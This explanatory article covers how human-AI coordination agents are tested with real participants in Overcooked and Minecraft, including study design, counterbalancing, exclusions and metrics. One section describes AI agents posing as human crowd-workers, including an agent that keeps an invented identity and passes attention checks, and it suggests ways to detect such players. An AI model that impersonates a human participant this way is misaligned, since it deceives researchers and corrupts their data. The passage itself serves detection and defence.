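# How AI assistants are tested with real people in Overcooked, Minecraft, simulated homes and caregiving robots

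## What is being tested, and who plays the user

Researchers in human-AI coordination train software agents to work with a person on a shared task, such as cooking soup in a video game, building a house out of blocks, doing chores in a simulated home, or, for a robot, providing physical care. Nearly all of the training happens without people, because a learning agent needs more practice than any volunteer would sit through. Much of the testing also happens without people, so researchers have to run a study with human participants to find out whether the finished agent helps them.

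An *assistance testbed* is a game, simulator or robot task in which a trained agent works with a person, or a stand-in for one, and researchers score how much the agent helps. The trained agent is the *assistant*, and it can be a game character, a simulated robot or a real robot. A program that plays the person's part is a *proxy partner*.

### A house with a hidden plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a testbed of this kind on the block-building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. At the start, the software picks a house from a collection that earlier Minecraft players designed. The person sees the house as a translucent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant sees the blocks already in the world and what the person does, but never the blueprint. It can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing,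 but it cannot ask questions.

Laidlaw and colleagues saw their assistant help a person build a house in several ways. When the person outlined the foundation, the assistant dug it out, which required knowing very little about the house. When the person later started on a roof, the assistant worked out its shape and finished it while the person built something else. When the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one of the surplus blocks and the assistant broke the others. Final decorations are harder because the rest of the house gives few clues to them. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, so the assistant cannot simply memorize them all.

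Scoring is easy in this world because the software can count how many blocks would have to change to turn the current structure into the blueprint. A correct action lowers the count by one and a wrong one raises it. The software also logs who did what, so a researcher can see whether the person ended up with the same house while doing less work.

The other common testbed is Overcooked, a cooking game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) simplified for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it, and each delivery earns points for both. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that have used the game to study how agents work with unfamiliar partners. Both players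 know the goal, so the score measures how well they coordinate, including how they divide the tasks and stay out of each other's way. The score in the Minecraft task also depends on how well the assistant works out what the person wants, because only the person knows the goal.

Testbeds also differ in how much the players depend on each other. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, sort testbeds by this dependence, by how closely the task resembles real work and by how sophisticated the agents are, and they think dependence probably matters most. One person can build the Minecraft house alone, and the assistant only makes it quicker. In the Overcooked kitchen that Carroll and colleagues call Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a dish without the other.

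### Three kinds of partner

The easiest way to score an assistant is to pair it with a copy of itself, which takes only computing time. Many agents also learn this way, a method known as *self-play*. Researchers can then see whether the agent can do the task at all, and how well a team does when both halves have identical habits. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system averages 24.61 points out of 25 in Hanabi self-play. But agents trained this way often do badly with new teammates, because they come to rely on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. A somewhat stricter check, *cross-play*, pairs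 the agent with one from a separate run of the same training. Zhang and colleagues report cross-play scores for this reason, though the test still doesn't involve a person.

A proxy partner takes more work at the beginning. Researchers have to record people playing and then build a model from the recordings, usually by *behavior cloning*, which means training a model to predict what a recorded person did in each situation. Carroll and colleagues had only about 16 recorded two-player games for each kitchen, while Dizdarević and colleagues had over 100,000 from a Hanabi website. Once the proxy exists, it takes almost no effort to use and never gets tired or drops out. Different laboratories can also test with the same proxy, which makes their results easier to compare. Each entrant to the Hanabi challenge, for example, plays 1,000 games with the same proxies.

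A proxy score shows whether an assistant copes with a partner who plays like the recorded people. This helps researchers decide which agents are worth testing with real people, and *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) used held-out agents, one of them a behavior-cloned model, for that purpose. Proxy scores are weaker evidence for claims about people. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with 45 real ones in a cooking simulator. The simulated users reproduced most of the human behavior but spoke to the assistant much more often, so an assistant that depends on being spoken to would do better with them than with real users.

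Then there are people. Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 of them through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, at an average of $19.46 an hour and with the approval of an ethics board. Each person played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, which comes to 438 games. The simulator in which Zhang and colleagues trained their agents runs at about 30,000 frames a second, so it gets through the same amount of play in roughly three seconds. The Minecraft study was smaller and cost more per head: $20 for each of 16 players, plus the time of an experienced Minecraft player who took a turn as the assistant. Nor can a researcher reset a participant. Someone who has met the assistant once is no longer a newcomer to it, and the first meeting is often the thing under study. (The usual name for working with a partner never met in training, with no practice together, is *zero-shot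 coordination*.)

Only a test with people can settle whether the assistant helps them and whether they like working with it. The results can differ from those of tests with simulated partners. Carroll and colleagues scored their Overcooked agents with copies of themselves, with a human proxy, and with 60 real users. Agents that had trained only with other agents did very well with themselves and far worse with the proxy. Their disadvantage was smaller with the real users, but still there.

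### Who meets which assistant

A *condition* is one version of the task that a study compares, such as working with the new assistant, an older assistant or no assistant. In a *between-subjects design*, each participant experiences only one condition. Carroll and colleagues used this design, pairing each user with one of three agents. In a *within-subjects design*, each participant experiences every condition, as when the 73 players each played with all six agents.

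Within-subjects designs need fewer people because each participant serves as their own control, as Hoffman and Zhao (2020) explain in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*. A slow player is slow with every assistant, so comparing that player's results across assistants cancels out the slowness. In a between-subjects study, a good assistant can look bad if a few slow players happen to be assigned to its group.

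When each person plays under every condition, the order of the conditions affects the results. People get used to the task, get tired of it, or lose interest once the novelty has gone. Suppose a player builds the same Minecraft house twice, and needs 200 actions the first time and 170 the second, purely because she now knows the house. Suppose also that the assistant does nothing. If every player builds alone first and with the assistant second, the researcher will wrongly credit the assistant with saving 30 actions, or 15%.

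*Counterbalancing* means varying the order across participants. Half the players now build alone first, and the other half start with the assistant:

| Group | First build | Second build |
|---|---|---|
| Alone first | alone: 200 actions | with assistant: 170 actions |
| Assistant first | with assistant: 200 actions | alone: 170 actions |

The average is now 185 actions both alone and with the assistant, so the false saving is gone. Practice still makes everyone faster, but it benefits both conditions equally. A real saving still shows up in the averages. Suppose the assistant truly saves 40 actions. The first group needs 200 alone and then 130 with help, while the second needs 160 with help and then 170 alone. The averages are 185 alone and 145 with help, a difference of 40. With the fixed order, the measured difference would have been 70.

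This works only if the first build changes performance on the second by the same amount in both orders. Ho and Min (2025) stress this condition in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* because researchers can't verify it in advance. Suppose players who start with the assistant learn a trick from watching it, so they improve by 50 actions on the second build while the others improve by 30. The assistant still saves 40 actions on first builds (200 without it, 160 with it), but it appears to save only 20 on second builds (150 without it, 130 with it). Ho and Min show that the usual estimate is a weighted average of the two comparisons. With equal groups that average is 30, so the extra learning would make the study underestimate the assistant's saving by a quarter.

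Comparing only the first builds is safe because no participant has done an earlier one, but it discards half the data. A practice round lets some of the early learning happen before measurement begins. In *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, MacKenzie advises checking afterwards whether the groups with different orders differ overall, and choosing a between-subjects design from the start if learning seems likely to carry over more from one condition than from the other. This seems likely with an assistant that continually demonstrates how to play well.

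With more conditions the orders multiply. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, so a study that covers them all needs 24 people, or 48, or 72; the same example appears in *Argus* (2020), a description of software for planning experiments. A *Latin square* gets by with four orders and any multiple of four people. It is a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and once in every column, and each row is the order for one group of participants. The simplest kind, which just shifts the letters along by one, has a flaw that MacKenzie points out: condition B comes straight after A in three of the four rows, so B keeps getting the benefit of practice on A. A balanced Latin square avoids this:

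| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Here every condition comes directly after every other condition exactly once. The Overcooked study by Zhang and colleagues had six conditions, which can be ordered in 720 ways, and they simply randomized the order.

### What participants know, and what to compare them with

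A study is *single-blind* when participants don't know which condition they are in. The Minecraft players, for example, were told nothing about their three assistants, not even whether the three were different. Blinding matters because people who know which assistant is the researcher's own may rate it more highly out of politeness. Experimenters can unintentionally reveal the condition by tone or gesture, so Hoffman and Zhao recommend hiding it from them too where practical.

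Ratings usually come from *Likert items*, statements that participants rate on a fixed scale of agreement. In the Overcooked study of *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), players rated the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Four Years in Review* that confusing Likert items with Likert scales is common in robotics papers. A Likert scale is a set of related items whose scores add up, so a "five-item scale" has five statements, while a "five-point item" is one statement with five possible answers.

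A score also needs a baseline for comparison. The *solo baseline* is the same person's performance with no assistant, such as the number of actions a Minecraft player needs to build the house alone. Without it, a study can show that one assistant beats another but miss that both slow people down. It requires a task that one person can finish, which rules out Forced Coordination. The *human-partner baseline* is the performance when a person takes the assistant's place. In the Minecraft study, this person was the experienced player, who, like the assistant, could not see the blueprint. This baseline gives some idea of how much help is possible, but an assistant can exceed it, and it depends a lot on who the person is. Carroll and colleagues used pairs of online workers, and in some kitchens a worker paired with their best agent outscored two workers together.

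### The order of the work

A study's setting limits nearly everything else about it. A browser game can reach dozens of strangers in their own homes, though some of them are probably watching television while they play. A Minecraft session or a simulated home takes more instruction and more of each person's time. Researchers who use a physical robot can see how people react to a real machine, but they can test far fewer people.

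Researchers next decide how many participants they need and, along with that, how they will analyze the results, since six games by one person count for less than one game each by six people. Hoffman and Zhao want the hypotheses written down before the study runs. They compare settling on a hypothesis after seeing the results to shooting first and drawing the target afterwards. The measures also have to be ready before the study. They suggest recording both what people do and what they say, but warn that the two may disagree.

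The last step, which researchers can easily skip once they have results with people, is to score the same assistants with a proxy partner and compare the rankings. If the rankings match, there is some reason to trust the proxy for screening the next batch, but if they differ, the laboratory has been using the wrong partner to choose its assistants.

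## Web studies with the cooking game Overcooked

The cheapest way to test an assistant with real people is to put it on a web page and pay strangers to play with it. Overcooked suits this well because a newcomer can learn the rules in a few minutes, needs only a keyboard, and produces a score within a minute or so. However, the researcher never sees the participants and has to judge from a log of key presses whether they understood the game, tried to play it, or were even at the keyboard.

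### A session from start to finish

Researchers recruit participants through crowd platforms, websites where people do small online jobs for pay. Carroll and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, while several later teams have used Prolific, where researchers can restrict who signs up. For *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues accepted only US residents who had finished at least 20 Prolific studies and had an approval rate of at least 95%. This filter keeps out some careless workers, but it also favors people who take many studies, and they may be quicker with an unfamiliar web game than the general public.

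Pay can be flat or depend on the score. Zhang and colleagues paid everyone $11 for a session with a median length of 34 minutes. Strouse and colleagues paid $4 plus 10 cents for each dish served. The bonus averaged $6.74, or about 67 dishes per person. Sessions averaged 31 minutes, so total pay was nearly $21 an hour. A bonus gives people only a weak reason to keep cooperating with a partner they find annoying, because at three or four dishes a game, someone who ruins a whole game loses about 35 cents.

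After an ethics committee has reviewed the study plan, participants read what the study involves and give their consent. They then complete a tutorial. In the Strouse study, twelve screens explained the keys, the ingredients and the bonus, and the participant then made a soup alone while the software prompted each step. Researchers can also use this practice round to exclude people who can't or won't make a soup alone. This is a much safer reason for exclusion than anything that happens later, because the participant hasn't met any agent yet.

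Next the software assigns the kitchen and the agent. Five kitchens that Carroll and colleagues designed have become standard:

- Cramped Room is so small that the players keep bumping into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each chef a separate work area, one better placed for filling pots and the other for delivering soup.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, and the players block each other unless they go round it in the same direction.
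- Forced Coordination puts the chefs in separate rooms, and one has to hand the ingredients to the other.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter, where the best pairs pass onions across instead of carrying them round.

Each participant may play in all five kitchens or only one. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one kitchen, either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After every game, their participants rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way" from 1 to 5.

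The main technical problem is lag. The game that Carroll and colleagues built runs through 400 steps in 60 seconds, so the agent has to choose an action every 150 milliseconds. If the agent runs on the laboratory's server, the game has to send the state of the kitchen to the server and receive the agent's action within that time. On a slow or distant connection, the action may arrive late. The game can then pause, which makes it jerky, or carry on while the agent stands still, which the player will take for bad teamwork.

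Some teams avoid this by sending the trained network to the participant's browser along with the game. Nothing has to cross the internet during play, and the browser uploads the log afterwards. The network has to be small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The agents of 2019 were, because they had only a few small layers, but newer agents can need much more computing. The agent in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) takes in the record of up to five earlier games before each action, and the paper compares computing times alongside its study with people. A researcher who keeps the agents on a server should log the delay on every action and check that it is about the same for all agents. Otherwise slow computing may lower an agent's score in a study meant to measure how well it plays.

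### Sixty users on Mechanical Turk

Carroll and colleagues set the pattern for these studies. Each of their 60 users, aged 20 to 59, was assigned one of three agents and played one 400-step game with it in each of the five kitchens. The first agent had learned by self-play. The second came from *population-based training*, in which several agents, here only three, train with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The third had started with self-play and then trained with a behavior-cloned model of human players, built from games the researchers had recorded.

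The agent trained on the human model scored higher than the other two agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five, its advantage over each of them was statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues suspect that it did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the human model played badly there, so the agent had learned to play with a partner unlike the real people.

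The recorded games suggest where the other agents lost points. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, and people used both, but the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one. It would stand waiting for someone to deal with that pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents trained without human data usually stuck to one direction of travel and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, people noticed that these agents always left the pot by the same route, even when someone was standing in it, and learned to keep clear. This adaptation probably helped the inflexible agents most, since an agent that already fits in with people gives them less to adapt to.

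Everyone played the kitchens in the same order, so differences between kitchens also include the effects of practice and fatigue. This doesn't affect comparisons between agents, because all three groups had the same order. After the study, the researchers found better training settings and updated their simulated results without running the study with people again. The published scores with simulated partners and with people therefore come from slightly different agents.

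### The games that were removed

In the recordings, Carroll and colleagues found some broken games, in which the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person was clearly not trying to cook, and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The users knew their partner was an AI, and the researchers guess that they were testing where it would break.

The researchers removed both kinds of games: 15 with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the agent trained on the human model. That was about 14% of the 300 games, since 60 people played five each.

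There is a good case for removing players who sabotage the game. A person who spends a minute blocking a doorway scores almost nothing with any agent, and a few such games add a lot of noise to groups of about 20 people. If each group has the same number of these players, removing them keeps the comparison fair and makes it more precise.

Problems arise when the agent influences who misbehaves. Suppose agents A and B both average 120 points with people who cooperate, and a spoiled game scores 20. Agent A is easy to work with, and 5 games in 100 are spoiled. Agent B is so inflexible that 25 people in 100 give up and start blocking it.

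| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Games with a cooperating player | 95 | 75 |
| Spoiled games | 5 | 25 |
| Average over all games | 115 | 95 |
| Average after removing spoiled games | 120 | 120 |

Removing the spoiled games hides a real 20-point difference, because B's worst fault is that it makes people stop cooperating. Keeping them can also bias the comparison, since an agent that reacts amusingly when pushed around might attract more mischief than a dull one and lose points for it.

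The counts of 15, 11 and 15 show no sign of a large bias of this kind in the 2019 study. But the researchers chose the games by reviewing them afterward, and "not trying" is a matter of judgment. Someone who knows which agent is playing, and which one is supposed to win, may judge differently without meaning to.

Carroll and colleagues also published an analysis with the excluded games put back. The averages look much the same but vary more. The agent trained on the human model is still significantly better than the population-trained one, but its difference from the self-play agent just misses significance, with a p-value of .06 instead of .01. The paper gives p < .01 for the overall difference among the three agents, but the reported test result, F(2,250) = 4.10, corresponds to about .018. The 250 should grow by one for each game added, but it is only 26 higher than in the main analysis.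 So 15 of the 41 excluded games probably stayed out even here, perhaps the ones in which nobody was playing.

The advantage over self-play therefore depends partly on the exclusions. It is the weaker part of the finding, although later studies with people have supported it.

A designer can avoid most of this argument by writing a mechanical exclusion rule before the study, such as "no key pressed for 20 seconds", which a script can apply without information about which agent was playing. Rules based on the practice round are even safer, because no agent can have caused what happened there. Carroll and colleagues took the best approach to games spoiled later on. They reported how many games were excluded for each agent and gave the result with and without those games. Neither Strouse and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues state an exclusion rule for their studies with people, so readers can't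 tell whether they removed any data.

Exclusions can also affect what an agent learns. Carroll and colleagues built their human models from recordings of two people playing together, after discarding pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could alone. That makes sense for modeling competent players, but it means the agent trained with a model of people who were trying and then played with some people who weren't.

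### Twenty games and a choice after every two

Strouse and colleagues kept the five kitchens but changed the study design. Their 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, and met every type of agent in the study. After every two games, they chose which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly, on a five-point scale, so each person gave ten preferences. Comparing two partners they had just met is easier than rating one agent from 1 to 5 with nothing to compare it to, and it doesn't matter if some participants give higher marks than others.

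The agent being tested had learned without human data. The researchers trained 32 agents by self-play and saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions of each. The new agent then practiced with all 96, so it met partners with different habits and skill levels. When paired with people, it delivered more dishes on average than any other agent tested, and participants preferred it to all of them.

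One rival, an agent trained with a human model in the same way as the 2019 winner, lost to the new agent but again beat self-play. Its win over self-play is useful support for the earlier study because it comes from a different laboratory, with its own version of the game, a different crowd platform and a within-subjects design. Its loss to the new agent is a little less certain, because Strouse and colleagues trained their human models on about a third less data than Carroll and colleagues had. A version trained on more data might have come closer.

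At the end, participants answered an open question about their partners. Some wrote that certain partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while other partners got stuck until the person moved. Another participant valued partners who accepted tomatoes and plates from a slower player. Such comments take very little effort to collect and can help a researcher decide what to look for in the logs. Strouse and colleagues then measured how much each agent moved and how evenly it used the two pots. Their own agent used both pots about equally, as the people did, while the other agents strongly favored one.

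### Studies since 2023

The study by Zhang and colleagues, from November 2026, is a good example of current practice. Each of the 73 participants played with all six agents in a single kitchen, and for every game the software drew one of eight training runs of the agent. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same method with different *random seeds* (the starting numbers for that chance) can produce agents with different habits. Drawing from eight runs tests the method rather than a single agent that may be a lucky one. However, each trained agent plays only about nine games with people, too few to say much about it individually.

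The researchers' own agent had trained with varied partners in thousands of computer-generated kitchens, but never in the two that participants used. Four of the five agents it was compared with had trained in those two kitchens. It still scored significantly higher than all of them, and participants found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) had 40 Prolific participants play six games each, one with each agent. For each agent, they picked one of five training runs at random. They used only the two kitchens they considered hardest: Counter Circuit, and a version of it with both tomatoes and onions, where players also have to agree on a recipe. Their agent scored 38% higher than the best earlier agent in the two-ingredient version,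 but did not differ significantly from it in plain Counter Circuit. The 38% difference is more informative than the reported p-values. One of them is around 10<sup>-180</sup>, far smaller than a test that treated each of the 40 participants as one data point could produce.

Kang, Lee and colleagues, in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also had 40 participants but asked far more of each. Everyone played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens. The web page logged every collision, so they could report collisions per delivery as well as the score. Their agent came first in every kitchen and collided least. Thirty-five minutes is a lot of play for one sitting, so counterbalancing the order of the games is essential.

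Wang and colleagues instead used one kitchen and had each participant play eight games in a row with each of four agents. The order of the agents was random, and neither the 36 participants nor the experimenters knew which agent was playing. The new agent averaged 63.5 points against 53.0 for the best rival, and half of the participants chose it as their favorite.

The largest study of the group, *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), recruited 130 participants, each of whom compared the new agent with one rival drawn at random. This design is efficient for testing whether the new agent beats each rival, because everyone meets the new agent, nobody has to remember more than two partners, and the session stays short. It is much less useful for ranking the rivals against each other, since no participant met two of them. Participants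 judged how well they understood each agent's intentions, how much it contributed and how good the teamwork was, then ranked the two agents for fluency, preference and mutual understanding. They clearly favored the new agent. Li and colleagues measured objective performance in games with other agents and with a human proxy, so the study with people mainly collected opinions. The team also released its study software, with the consent form, instructions, questionnaires and agents in one package that other laboratories can adapt.

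| Study | People | Kitchens in the study | Agents per person | Games with each agent | Games in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 300 |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | 5 | about 4 | 2,280 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 240 |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1,400 |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1,152 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 438 |

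The totals are calculated from the study designs, before any exclusions. The number of participants is a poor guide to the total amount of play. Wang and colleagues had the fewest participants but nearly four times as many games as the 2019 study.

### Few kitchens and short games

Five small kitchens are not many, and several of these studies used only one or two. Researchers usually justify this by saying that easy kitchens waste participants' time, because a study can't separate the agents if every decent one scores close to the maximum. Chaudhary and colleagues think this is why their agent only tied in Counter Circuit. This is a fair reason to drop a kitchen, but it doesn't show that the remaining kitchens represent the ones dropped. Kang and colleagues found that earlier methods did well in some kitchens and poorly in others, so the choice of kitchens can determine which agent wins.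 A team that uses only two should choose them before seeing any results with people.

Zhang and colleagues tested their agent with new people in two kitchens that were also new to it. They also tested it in 100 other kitchens, but only with other agents as partners, so the evidence that it can work with a new person in a new kitchen comes only from the first two.

The games are also very short. At the speed of the 2019 game, 200 steps last half a minute. Researchers who study zero-shot coordination reply that they want to measure the first meeting, which is reasonable for a robot that meets strangers all day. But most assistants would work with the same person for weeks, and people adjust to a partner quickly, as the users in Cramped Room did within a single game. So a score from the first minute may exaggerate how much an odd but predictable habit hurts teamwork, and may miss faults that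 only become annoying after an hour.

Wang and colleagues have given the most direct response so far by using eight games in a row. Their agent adapts to a partner using the record of their recent games, which a single game would not have shown. Nine of the participants' comments described it as adapting, more than for any other agent. With simulated partners, however, it kept improving for up to about 15 games, so eight may be too few to show its full benefit. We also can't tell from an average over eight games whether the agent adapted to the person or the person adapted to the agent. Plotting each agent's score game by game would help, since people get the same practice with all four agents.

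### Partners labeled "AI", and unusual play

Participants usually know that they are playing with a machine. Kang and colleagues' web page labels the participant's chef "You" and the other chef "AI", although it doesn't show which of the seven agents is playing. Knowing that their partner is a machine changes how people behave. It probably prompted the mischief of 2019, and it may also make people forgive their partner less or follow its lead more.

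Labeling the partner as an AI matters little when a study compares agents, because every agent has the same label, but it matters a lot when a study compares an agent with a human partner. If participants know whether they are working with a person or an AI, the two groups differ in what they believe about their partner as well as in the partner's skill. A researcher could hide the difference by telling everyone that the partner may be a person or a program, provided that both are possible. But real users of an assistant will know that it is an AI, so the label makes a study more realistic if the question is how much the assistant will help them.

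The participants who tried to break the agents also had a good reason. An agent trained by self-play has only seen kitchen situations that two copies of itself create. If a person puts an onion on an unusual counter or stands where its training partner never stood, the agent may freeze or repeat a useless action.

Carroll and colleagues had already considered that practice with the human model might have helped because the model's erratic play showed the agent more situations, rather than because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely but conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler and colleagues tested the idea with agents by adding situations that an unfamiliar partner might create to self-play training. Separately trained agents then worked together successfully. They concluded that most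 failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations rather than from clashing conventions, and that the game is a poor test of coordination with strangers. Their new version hides some information from each player and adds chance events, so each player has to work out what the other knows.

A high score with people in the original game therefore shows that the agent copes when a person does something unexpected, which any useful assistant needs to do. It is weaker evidence that the agent understands its partner. Zhang and colleagues still used the original kitchens in late 2026 and named the newer benchmarks as a next step.

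The spoiled games are also worth studying, because household robots will eventually encounter bored children. A team could keep these games out of the main score and analyze them separately to see whether the agent recovers once the person goes back to cooking.

### AI agents posing as participants

Crowd platforms have always had careless workers, and some of their workers may now be AI agents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that fills in online surveys while keeping up a consistent invented identity. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions researchers insert to catch people who aren't reading. The study shows that this kind of fraud is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Even so, passing an attention check is now weak evidence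 that a worker is a person paying attention. Requiring a 95% approval rate doesn't keep AI agents out either, since an agent that submits tidy answers will earn one.

A real-time game is probably better protected than a survey against people who use AI to take part for them. Survey respondents can take as long as they like, but Overcooked requires a decision five to seven times a second. A general-purpose AI agent that looks at a screenshot, thinks and then presses a key is likely to be much too slow, and its chef would be idle most of the time. Cheating at scale is also less profitable. One program can fill in thousands of similar surveys, but a program that plays one laboratory's cooking game earns about $11 per account and is then useless until another laboratory runs a similar study.

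The protection is far from complete. The code of the standard game is public, and so are trained agents and models of human players that play it at full speed. Anyone with a current coding assistant could connect one of them to a browser in an afternoon. The damage would be worse than in most fields, because the researcher would report a game between two programs as a test with a person. A slow, clumsy AI player could also do harm by passing for a human beginner.

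The game protects only the score from cheating. The ratings and comments come from an ordinary survey afterward, and a participant who plays honestly can still have a chatbot fill it in. If someone barely touched the keys but wrote fluent, thoughtful comments, researchers should be suspicious of both the gameplay and the comments.

The logs can help researchers check whether a person or a program was playing. People pause, press keys that do nothing and take a fraction of a second to react when something changes. Strouse and colleagues found that their participants stood still far more than agents usually do. Researchers can compare each participant's timing with that of people who played in the laboratory, and each participant's choices with those of the published agents. They could also swap two keys without warning during the practice round, since a person would fumble for a few seconds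 and then adjust. Someone determined to cheat could imitate all of this, but few people are likely to bother for $11 a session.

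## Player studies in Minecraft

Minecraft studies, unlike those in Overcooked, involve a goal that only the person knows. This makes them slower and more complicated to run, and they usually have fewer participants. The house-building study by Laidlaw and colleagues, which had 16 players, is a good one to examine closely because they describe nearly every step.

### Linking a trained assistant to the real game

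Minecraft runs too slowly for an agent that has to practice on thousands of builds, so Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simplified simulator of the building task in Python and C. It runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft, and the assistant learned entirely inside it.

To let people play with the finished assistant, the researchers connected the simulator to the real game through Malmo, a Microsoft add-on that lets programs read and control Minecraft. The researcher starts one copy of the game for the person and one for the assistant, and turns on the blueprint only in the person's copy. When the person places a block, the add-on detects it, and the simulator translates it into one of its own actions and updates its grid. The assistant chooses its next action based on that grid, and the add-on performs the action in Minecraft, where the person sees another character place or break a block.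 The assistant therefore gets the same kind of input as in training.

The person can also show the full blueprint, show only the blocks that could go in next, or hide the blueprint to see what is already there.

Speed matters as much here as in a web study. Before acting, the assistant simulates 100 possible continuations in training but only 20 in testing, about as many as an older gaming graphics card could run in real time. The instructions for the study's public software package, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* on PyPI, suggest cutting this to one on a computer without a graphics card. The package prints a warning whenever a step takes too long. A laboratory that repeats the study should keep those warnings with its data, since a player will blame the assistant for a slow computer.

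### The session, step by step

1. The participant answers questions about age, gender and gaming experience, including hours spent in Minecraft.
2. The researchers explain the task and hand over a short guide to the controls, the rules of the game and the blueprint.
3. The participant builds a house alone, for practice.
4. The participant builds the same house four more times: alone, with an imitation-trained assistant, with the new assistant, and with an experienced human player.
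5. After each build, the participant fills in a questionnaire.
6. The participant receives a $20 gift card.

The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict what a builder would do next, then learned to copy a human helper from recordings. The new assistant learned by playing an *assistance game*, in which two players share a goal that only one of them knows. It practiced with a simulated builder and had to infer which house to build from the builder's actions.

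Laidlaw and colleagues gave each participant a different house from a set they had kept out of training. The human helper hadn't seen these houses either. To vary the order of the conditions, the researchers drew four random orders and used a Latin square to derive 16 from them, one per participant. This should put each condition in each position for four people. The study was single-blind, though participants knew when they were building alone.

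The software ends a build when the house is complete. The main measure depends on this, because action counts are only comparable if everyone stops at the same point. A player who gave up halfway would have a low count despite not finishing the house.

The questionnaire has ten questions. Participants rate their own performance and the assistant's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5, then agree or disagree with statements, such as that the assistant understood their intentions, that it learned from its mistakes and that they preferred building with it to building alone. Laidlaw and colleagues asked separately whether people wanted the assistant to be more active and whether they wanted it to be less active. This helps designers because an assistant that does too little and one that does too much can get the same low rating for helpfulness.

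### What the players thought, and how much work they saved

| Assistant | Average helpfulness, 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Assistance game | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants' comments fit their ratings. They were impressed that the new assistant learned from corrections, and they found the imitation-trained one no help at all. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the new assistant once as nearly as helpful as the human and elsewhere as well short of the human. The second description seems more accurate to me, since the new assistant was rated 0.9 points lower on a 5-point scale.

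The objective measure is the *normalized action count*, which is the number of blocks a player placed or broke with an assistant divided by the number the same player placed or broke alone. A ratio of 0.8 means the player placed or broke 20% fewer blocks with the assistant. A ratio above 1 means the assistant created extra work, for example by putting blocks in the wrong place that the player then had to remove.

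Raw counts would be hard to compare because players differ in skill and, in this study, also in the size of their houses. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem:

| Player | Actions alone | Actions with assistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, small house | 120 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Average player, medium house | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |
| Beginner, large house | 400 | 420 | 1.05 |

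The three players took a total of 720 actions alone and 670 with the assistant, a reduction of 7%. The beginner took more than half of all the actions, so this figure depends mostly on one player. Averaging the three players' ratios counts each player equally and gives 0.87, a reduction of 13%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful because it measures how much the assistant helps a typical player. The individual ratios are more useful still, because they show that the assistant helped two players and hindered the third.

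The ratio depends on a single solo build, so if a player has a bad round alone and needs 240 actions instead of 200, every assistant tested with that player will look better than it is. This affects comparisons between assistants less, since all of that player's ratios use the same solo count. The ratio also leaves out walking, looking around and waiting. A player who stands still for a minute while the assistant finishes the roof saves many actions but may save no time. A study could easily measure this by also recording how long each build takes.

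With the new assistant, players needed significantly fewer actions than they did alone (p < 0.05). Laidlaw and colleagues show the change in a box plot, on an axis from 40% fewer actions to 20% more, but don't state the average. In simulation, the same assistant had reduced the number of actions a model of a human player needed by about 27%.

### Were these good choices?

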